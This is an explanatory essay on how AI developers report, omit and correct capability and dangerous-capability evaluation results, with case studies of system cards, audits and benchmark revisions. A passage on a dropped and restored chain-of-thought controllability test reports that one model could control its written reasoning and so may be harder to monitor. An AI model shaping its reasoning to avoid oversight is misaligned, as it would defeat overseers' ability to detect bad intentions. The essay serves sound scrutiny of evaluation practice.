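In the technical report, Google added that the best runs achieved between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. It said the result was still below its alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because RE-Bench's tasks are short and self-contained, which should make them especially easy for AI. That reason is sensible, but the explanation includes neither the threshold nor the date when Google set it, so readers can't rule out that Google chose it after seeing the result. The PACE team's new recovery criteria raised the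 same doubt. In Google's favour, it made the correction itself, and the new number was less reassuring than the old one.

AI Lab Watch, which monitors developers' safety practices, gives two more examples. Anthropic got 0.21 on part of RE-Bench with its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable but didn't explain why. Meta reported very weak results on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, success on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but a test that misses this much can't rule danger out. AI Lab Watch says it picked striking examples because developers disclose too little for a systematic comparison, so the examples show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

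### What a low danger score can hide

Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. By the same arithmetic as for trials with many outcomes, a model that solves a hacking challenge in 10% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had disclosed about their dangerous-capability tests as of July 2025. For hacking challenges, Anthropic reported success within 30 attempts and OpenAI within 12, so the same model would look more capable in Anthropic's report. For tests of whether a model could improve itself, OpenAI often counted a single attempt. The institute found no information on attempts or tools from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no dangerous-capability tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

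The choice of version can also hide a capability. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, so a test that counts refusals as failures will produce a low score even if the model could answer correctly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives an example from chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests, but o1 did better on the underlying knowledge, with 70–75% of its answers correct against 55% for Claude. This would make o1 more useful to someone who got around the safeguards, which is a reason for developers to report tests from both before and after adding them. In the institute's comparison, only Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had tested a version without safeguards.

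A token limit is less obvious than a refusal, but it can have the same effect. Testers usually stop a model after it has read and written a fixed number of tokens, which are small pieces of text. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that larger token budgets substantially raised success rates on hacking tasks, and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the length of task that models can complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with a smaller budget.

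*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited. Keeping that configuration fixed doesn't solve the problem for dangerous capabilities, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A developer that uses the same token budget every year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

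## Checking an AI developer's report for selective results

A reader checking an AI developer's report usually has no registered plan to compare it with, but can build a rough substitute from public documents.

### A substitute for the missing plan

1. Save dated copies of the new report and the developer's previous one, because developers sometimes revise these documents after publication.
2. List every evaluation in the previous report. Add anything that the developer has committed to testing in its safety framework, which is its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and any benchmark that most of its main rivals report.
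3. Code each evaluation on the list as kept, dropped or redefined in the new report. Code anything that appears only in the new report as new.
4. For each change, search the new report for a reason and write down what you find.
5. For each result behind an important claim, record the model version, harness, number of tasks, attempts per task and margin of error. If the developer left any of these out, record that too.
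6. Look for results on the same benchmark from someone else.

The safety framework is the closest of these documents to a protocol, because the developer has promised to follow it. But it usually names a danger to test for, such as help with biological weapons, and leaves the choice of test open. The previous report is much more specific, and the developer normally published it before finishing the new model. It doesn't commit the developer to reporting the same benchmarks again, though. Rivals' reports are the weakest guide, since Baack and colleagues found that most benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements. They help mainly when this developer omits a benchmark that nearly all the others report.

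### Two system cards compared

Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. Both have detailed contents lists, which are enough for an initial check for selective results.

Of the 43 tests in the capabilities section of the May list, 23 were still there under the same name eight weeks later, in July. Five had a new name or version, and 15, more than a third, were gone. The July list also had 14 new tests. The table shows some of these changes, along with three tests from the safety sections. Its last column also uses Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September.

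| Test | May list | July list | Code | Further information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Yes | Yes | Kept | Also in the September list |
| ProgramBench (programming) | Yes | Yes | Kept | Moved under the heading "Long context" |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | Redefined | Version 2.0 again in September |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | No | Dropped | Still absent in September |
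| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Version 2.1 | No | Dropped | Version 4.0 in September |
| RiemannBench (mathematics) | No | Yes | New | Absent in September |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | Yes | No | Dropped | Not mentioned in the July summary |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | No | Yes | New | Anthropic identifies it as new in the July summary; absent in September |
| Chain-of-thought controllability (whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning) | Yes | No | Dropped | Back in September |

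Before calling a test dropped without explanation, a checker should search the whole card for its name, not just the headings. A test that no longer has its own heading may still have a score in a summary table, and the reason for a change may be in a paragraph about something else.

### What the codes can and cannot show

A developer may drop a benchmark because models had saturated it, scoring so high that it no longer separated good models from better ones. Previous scores are the best evidence of this. GPQA Diamond is a plausible case, because several leading models were already scoring around 85% in 2025. The case is weaker for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the best score in a table in R&D World (2026) was 88.0%, for Claude Mythos 5, which left some room for improvement. But the September card includes newer versions of Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE, both coding tests missing in July, so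 Anthropic may have been between versions. A third report can therefore change how a reader interprets a gap between two others.

Cost is another possible reason. Anthropic says in the July card that it may omit expensive investigations of catastrophic risks, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier of capability. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. This policy is reasonable, but the developer has to rely partly on the tests it did run to judge whether a model advances the frontier.

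That explanation does not clearly cover the controllability test, which matters because developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. When the test returned in September, Anthropic reported an unfavourable result. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Publishing this shows that Anthropic does not hide every bad result, but how Opus 5 would have done is still unknown.

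If a dropped benchmark is public, an outsider can run it on both the old model and the new one. Suppose the new model gains an average of six points on the benchmarks the developer kept and loses an average of one point on those it dropped. As with unreported trial outcomes, that difference would be much better evidence of selection than a count of the dropped benchmarks.

A redefined test may be an improvement, but its results can't be compared with those of earlier models unless the developer runs them on the new version too. Developers can also change their thresholds. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic printed the old and new wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to make weapons with the potential to do far more damage than Covid-19. The new wording requires more of the model, which has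 to stand in for scarce human experts, but less of the weapons, which only need to be capable of damage comparable to Covid-19. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions would still hold. COMPare's rule would count this as a declared change, and readers can judge it because they have both versions.

A new test deserves some suspicion because the developer may have seen the result before deciding to include it. It deserves less if an outside organisation created it, the developer also reports scores for its older models, and the test stays in later reports. CyScenarioBench was in only one of the three cards. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reported. Readers can't tell from the contents list whether CyScenarioBench would have been another exception.

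A test that appears in both a developer's old and new reports may have changed between them. R&D World notes that Anthropic updated Opus 4.8's scores in its next system card, and that changes to the harness affected some of the comparisons. Readers can detect this quickly by looking up the old model's score in both reports. If the scores differ, something about the test has changed, and readers should measure the new model's gain from the updated score.

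### Settings and margins of error

The same R&D World table shows why developers should report the settings behind each score. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's safety filter was triggered during a task, the older Opus 4.8 took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 therefore reflects the safeguards and harnesses as well as the models.

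Rivals' scores need particular care because Anthropic, like Google, generally took them from other sources for the September card. When a developer reports the best result from several effort settings, the reader should also look for the results at the others. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to say that Fable 5 had done best on one business simulation at the "high" setting, not "max".

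If the developer gives no margin of error, a reader can often estimate one from the number of questions. For a single attempt at each of n questions, with a share p answered correctly, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that gets 70% of 33 questions right has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 86%. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Running each question several times makes the score more stable but does not make up for having few questions.

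### STREAM, a checklist for dangerous-capability tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a more detailed checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
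| --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and how the testers tried to get the best performance |
| Performance | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
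| Baseline | How human experts did, or why that comparison would not be suitable |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about the results |

When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

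*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM standard to three reports from 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, settled disagreements in meetings, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before the standard, so the developers could not have been following it.

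Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the researchers' 23 criteria on at least one test, including eight fully. No report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

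None of the three reports contained a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would withdraw its conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and the steps towards making them, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment.

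A missing detail can change what a result means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its earlier models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. One of those comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI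 could not have followed that recommendation.

These three reports are now old, but at least one of the gaps seems to remain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the new model did not cross the upper threshold for biological weapons but asks what higher score would have crossed it.

A threshold is not enough if the developer can set the result aside. In July, Anthropic reported that a version of Opus 5 without safeguards was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. In September, a similar version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range linked to Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may be right, since failing an easy test is more informative than passing one.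 But a developer that decides what a high score means only after seeing it can dismiss every high score as a flaw in the test while still accepting low scores as reassurance. STREAM therefore also asks whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong.

STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and no item on its checklist covers tests that the developer ran but left out of its report. A developer could meet every criterion for the five tests it published without mentioning a sixth, so the comparison with earlier reports is still necessary.

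### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled a database of 101,955 published results from developers and outside testers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checked how many of the results had the basic information needed to repeat the test.

For a simple benchmark, the database's required fields were the maximum length of the model's output and its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Tests in which the model works through a task with tools also required details such as the harness and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries included none.

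The zero probably understates how much developers report. The database takes its entries from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, so it could lack a setting that a developer explained in the text of a system card. Anthropic, for example, discusses effort levels and token budgets in its cards. Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. Their figure is good evidence that public collections rarely include the settings behind a score, but weaker evidence that nobody published those settings.

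The audit also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, usually not the developer. The share reported only by the developer was highest for benchmarks of tool use, at just 15.1%. The main problem is therefore that most pairs have no second result to compare with the first.

Scores often differed when several organisations reported the same metric. The database had 181 such groups of results, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporter, but many of these roughly 900 pairs probably have no metric in common. The 51.9% figure is more useful for judging how often comparable results differ, though it comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the database.

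The threshold is also the same for every benchmark, regardless of how much scores vary by chance. Suppose two testers each run the same model once on 30 questions, and it has an 80% chance of getting any question right. Their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about 60% of the time. With 500 questions, this will happen only about 5% of the time. We can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to chance without knowing how many of the 181 groups involved small benchmarks.

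### Why Epoch AI found much closer agreement

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, got a more reassuring result. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond with the score from its own test.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
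| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. The Mistral score came from an outside tester whose result the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. Chance could easily produce that pattern. But Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison rules out exaggeration of more than about four to six points on this benchmark but could have missed smaller amounts.

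The two studies are compatible because they looked at different kinds of results. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools, so the harness can't vary much. Epoch AI also tested every model by a consistent method. The audit compared results that several organisations had published, each using its own settings. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, where the harness makes such a large difference, two testers could both report honestly and still disagree by far more than 5%.

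Independent testers also have to choose how to score a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The first method suits a customer whose product switches models automatically, and the others are better for judging Fable 5 by itself. If an independent score differs from the developer's, that is a reason to compare the methods before suspecting either party.

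A developer may have reported results selectively even if an independent evaluator gets similar scores, because rerunning a published test can confirm the score but can't show why the developer chose to publish it. Epoch AI's result for Llama 4 Maverick was within three points of Meta's, yet Meta had advertised that release with a Chatbot Arena score from a different version of the model.

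## How AI evaluation results are corrected after publication

A reader who finds a mistake in a medical paper can write to the journal. Most AI developers publish their evaluation reports on their own websites and decide for themselves whether to correct them. They can correct a report much faster than a journal can, sometimes within hours, but they can also change a number without leaving any record of the change. No index links corrections to the original reports the way PubMed does for medical papers.

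Corrections take four main forms:

| Form | Who controls it | Does the old figure stay visible? | Who finds out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated changelog in the report | The developer | Only if the developer repeats it in the changelog | People who open the report again |
| Unannounced edit | The developer | Only in archived copies | People who compare copies |
| New version of the benchmark | The benchmark's maintainer | Yes, if the maintainer keeps the old page online | People who follow the maintainer |
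| Retirement of the benchmark | Each developer and leaderboard separately | Yes, in every report that used it | People who read the announcement, if there is one |

None of these automatically reaches someone who has already copied the old figure into an article or a leaderboard.

### Changelogs in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 both open with a changelog. The Sonnet 4.6 entry concerns BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Some of the answers have leaked online, so a model can come across a leaked answer instead of working it out. Anthropic uses software to detect such cases. On 6 March 2026, 17 days after publishing the card, Anthropic reported that an improved version had detected nine more. It counted all nine answers as wrong, which lowered the model's best score from 74.72% to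 74.01%.

Anthropic had also tested a setup in which several agents work together, and the software flagged 11 of its answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. Five answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. For the single agent, Anthropic had instead counted every flagged answer as wrong. That method was stricter, because the model might have solved some of those nine questions without the leaks.

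Readers can check Anthropic's arithmetic because it published the old scores and the number of answers affected. Nine answers account for 0.71 points, so the benchmark must have about 1,270 questions. If the multi-agent test used the same questions, losing six answers should have lowered the score by about 0.47 points. It fell by 0.55, which is closer to seven answers. The difference is trivial and may have a simple explanation.

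According to the entry, Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the scores for other configurations may still include leaked answers. The changelog lists no changes to other models' scores. These gaps matter little here because the standard error for a benchmark of this size is about 1.2 points, which is larger than the whole correction.

The correction to the Opus 4.5 card was more important because it concerned the model's training data. ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark from ARC Prize, has a public training set, a public test set and a semi-private set for official scores. Anthropic had stated that it trained the model only on the public training set. In an entry dated 24 November 2025, it said it had actually used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set, parts of which the model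 had probably seen in training, with a chart of semi-private scores. The semi-private set is a fairer test because Anthropic did not train on its puzzles.

Anthropic describes the old chart in the entry but gives none of its numbers, so a reader of the current card can't tell how much the scores changed. The entry also confusingly states that all reported numbers came from the semi-private set, although the old chart showed public ones. The same changelog lists the removal of a doubled "of" and the addition of a section on another benchmark, WebArena, so readers who only want to know which results changed have to read the entire list.

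### Unannounced edits to the Astra launch post

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post with a table of results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to reconstruct how the table changed over the following day. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then withdrew it. It would not give the reason but said the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures. By the time most people could read the post that afternoon, five metrics had changed, and some changed again later.

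| Result | Model | First archived copy | Later copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% again |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | No change |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% again |
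| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| HealthBench Professional (health care) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |

The temporary changes to the hallucination and mathematics results made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth, and its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from 10 points to 20. The health care changes helped Anthropic's models. The cybersecurity change doubled the score of OpenAI's previous model, which made Astra's progress look smaller. OpenAI later said it might restore the original score of 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't use.

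OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models can do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. The changes went in both directions, which supports this account. OpenAI would have been unlikely to raise Anthropic's health care scores if it were only trying to make its own model look better.

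The changes in the mathematics scores were also smaller than they seemed. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and results normally cover the other 41. Each problem is therefore worth 2.4 points, and Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. The drop of almost ten points meant four fewer problems solved. But readers could not tell which of the three scores was the best estimate, or why OpenAI had replaced one with another.

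The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions, and that doing so is good for marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than chance.

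OpenAI did disclose in the post that each score was the highest at any effort setting. This probably explains another change, to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's max-effort result with the memory-preserving harness. The published post gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% at high effort.

The edits may all have been honest, but OpenAI should have announced them. Anyone who copied the 2% hallucination rate on the evening of 3 September had a number that OpenAI abandoned within about a day, and could learn this only by checking the post again. Chen suggested that companies report what has changed about a test whenever they revise its results.

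### A new version of FrontierMath

Sometimes the developer reports its score correctly but the benchmark contains errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a combined 42%, which was more than the review had flagged.

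If each of those errors caused the right answer to count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version but the models ranked similarly. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but they understated how much of this mathematics the models could do.

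Comparing scores across the two versions of Tier 4 makes progress look faster than it was. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one. Some of that gap must reflect a better model, since correcting 19 faulty problems out of 50 could not account for all of it. But someone who copies both scores into one chart will attribute the whole gap to the model.

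Epoch AI handled the revision well. It warned readers a month before it had new scores, published the number of problems it changed, and kept the old results online under the title *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That page also has a changelog describing smaller repairs. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading software, so Epoch AI could re-grade the models' existing answers. The other was in the question itself, so the models had to try again, but Epoch AI re-ran only those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. A weaker model's score could therefore be too low by one problem out of 48, or about 2 percentage points.

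In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out, but it re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. The scores are therefore inconsistent, since some older models were tested with a tenth of the new budget.

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. But there is no obvious sign that the revision favoured OpenAI, since all the scores rose and an Anthropic model came first.

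### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark may have too many faults to be worth repairing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs that OpenAI selected from a larger set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

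Some of the tests reject correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI audited the 138 bug-fixing tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the tests required a detail that was not in the task description, such as a particular name for a new function. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

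OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, the highest score possible without such knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure further improvement.

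Models had also seen some of the answers in training, because the bugs come from public software projects whose fixes are online. This makes the models look better than they are. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a setting that the tests required but the task description did not. Those 31 tasks added 6 points to its score, though it may not have solved all of them from memory.

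OpenAI had a possible motive for dropping the benchmark. Six days earlier, Anthropic had published a table listing Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. But these differences are well within the margin of error, and OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model as well as its rivals'. OpenAI also published worked examples that other researchers can check, which is far more useful than dropping a benchmark from the next report without explanation.

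OpenAI could not withdraw SWE-bench Verified for everyone else, and the old scores remain in use. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark still lists results but labels it "Flawed". In September 2026, *Frontier Lag* used Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% as the starting point for a worked example of how weak test settings lower a score. The paper used this benchmark because few others have enough published results for such an exercise.

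### How one corrected claim spread

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the American test for becoming a lawyer. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the claim. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from.

OpenAI's technical report gives no source for it. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned in a footnote to a draft paper that, by a recent percentile chart, GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish them for its own similar exam. On its chart for February 2019, a score of 300 out of 400 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had 298. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier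 to beat. With other comparison groups, the same score looks less impressive:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People taking the exam in July | 68th percentile | 48th percentile |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

Among those who passed, Martínez places GPT-4 at the 45th percentile for the whole exam in one part of the article and at the 48th in another. Martínez also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution when estimating percentiles for first-time takers and for those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half but doubted the grading of the essays, so the total of 298 is uncertain. This doubt does not affect the lower percentiles, because Martínez calculated them from OpenAI's reported score.

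The correction was available early. Martínez's working paper of the same title (2023) went online on 18 May 2023, two months after the launch. Later documents used it in different ways:

- In March 2024, *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, described GPT-4 as having passed the exam and cited Martínez in a footnote without giving the lower percentiles. It did warn that passing once reveals little about how a model would handle real legal problems.
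- In April 2024, the New York State Bar Association published an article about the critique, Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. This was 13 months after OpenAI's announcement.
- In April 2025, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) gave the original claim together with Martínez's 68th and 45th percentiles. But it attributed the claim to the researchers who ran the test, not to OpenAI. A remark in a footnote had become a finding of an academic paper.

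All three documents cite Martínez, so they can't show how many other documents have repeated the top-10% claim without the correction. To find out, someone would have to search everything that cites the GPT-4 announcement or technical report, as Tatsioni and colleagues did for the vitamin E studies.

A comparison can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. After the Astra launch, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had printed the misleading comparison in its launch coverage and acknowledged this three days after the launch. ARC Prize had nothing to correct because it had published both of Astra's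 scores on launch day.

### Old models in new papers

The bar exam claim overstated what AI could do, but outdated results can understate it. *Frontier Lag* looks for this in 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. For each paper, the audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to measure the gap between the most capable model tested and the best one publicly available at the time.

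The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers with enough information. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year because researchers adopted new models more slowly than developers released them.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full text stated when the testing took place. For the others, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. The median was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and had the other necessary information. Researchers who report the date may be more careful to use a recent model, so this lower figure may not hold for the rest. Under every assumption tested, the typical paper was behind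 and the gap was growing.

In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or an older model. Only 174 of the 810 named such a model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit assumed meant GPT-3.5. A more generous assumption, based on the model ChatGPT used at the time, lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, although the papers are not wrong about the models they tested. If a 2026 paper reports that "AI" fails at a medical task but the researchers used a cheap model from 2024, the result may be true of that model and false of the ones doctors can now use. The audit did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model, so it can't show how many conclusions would change.

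Researchers do not seem to choose old models to make AI look bad. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points less far behind than those in papers with positive conclusions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Publication delays and the cost of newer models are more likely reasons, although the audit did not test them. The audit followed a preregistered plan and lists its departures, including a switch to a cheaper model for reading the papers.

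A corrected result can still become outdated. Martínez's 48th percentile is a better estimate than OpenAI's, but it is for a model from early 2023, so it doesn't show what AI can do in law in late 2026.

### What a sound correction would contain

A correction to a system card should give readers enough information to replace the old figure and to judge what else depends on it. It would contain:

1. The date of the correction and the version of the card that it changes.
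2. The old and new figures, with the number of tasks affected.
3. What went wrong and how the developer found out.
4. Whether the developer re-graded the answers, ran the test again or counted the affected answers as wrong.
5. Other results that may have the same fault, including those of earlier models and rivals, and which of them the developer has checked.
6. Every conclusion that relied on the old figure, and whether it still holds.
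7. A link to the previous version.
8. Where else the developer published the figure, and whom it has notified.

Anthropic's BrowseComp entry covers most of the first five points. The sixth is easy to neglect. Google corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's RE-Bench score but left the old description of the model in the card. For a safety test, the developer should also state whether the new result would have changed its decision to release the model.

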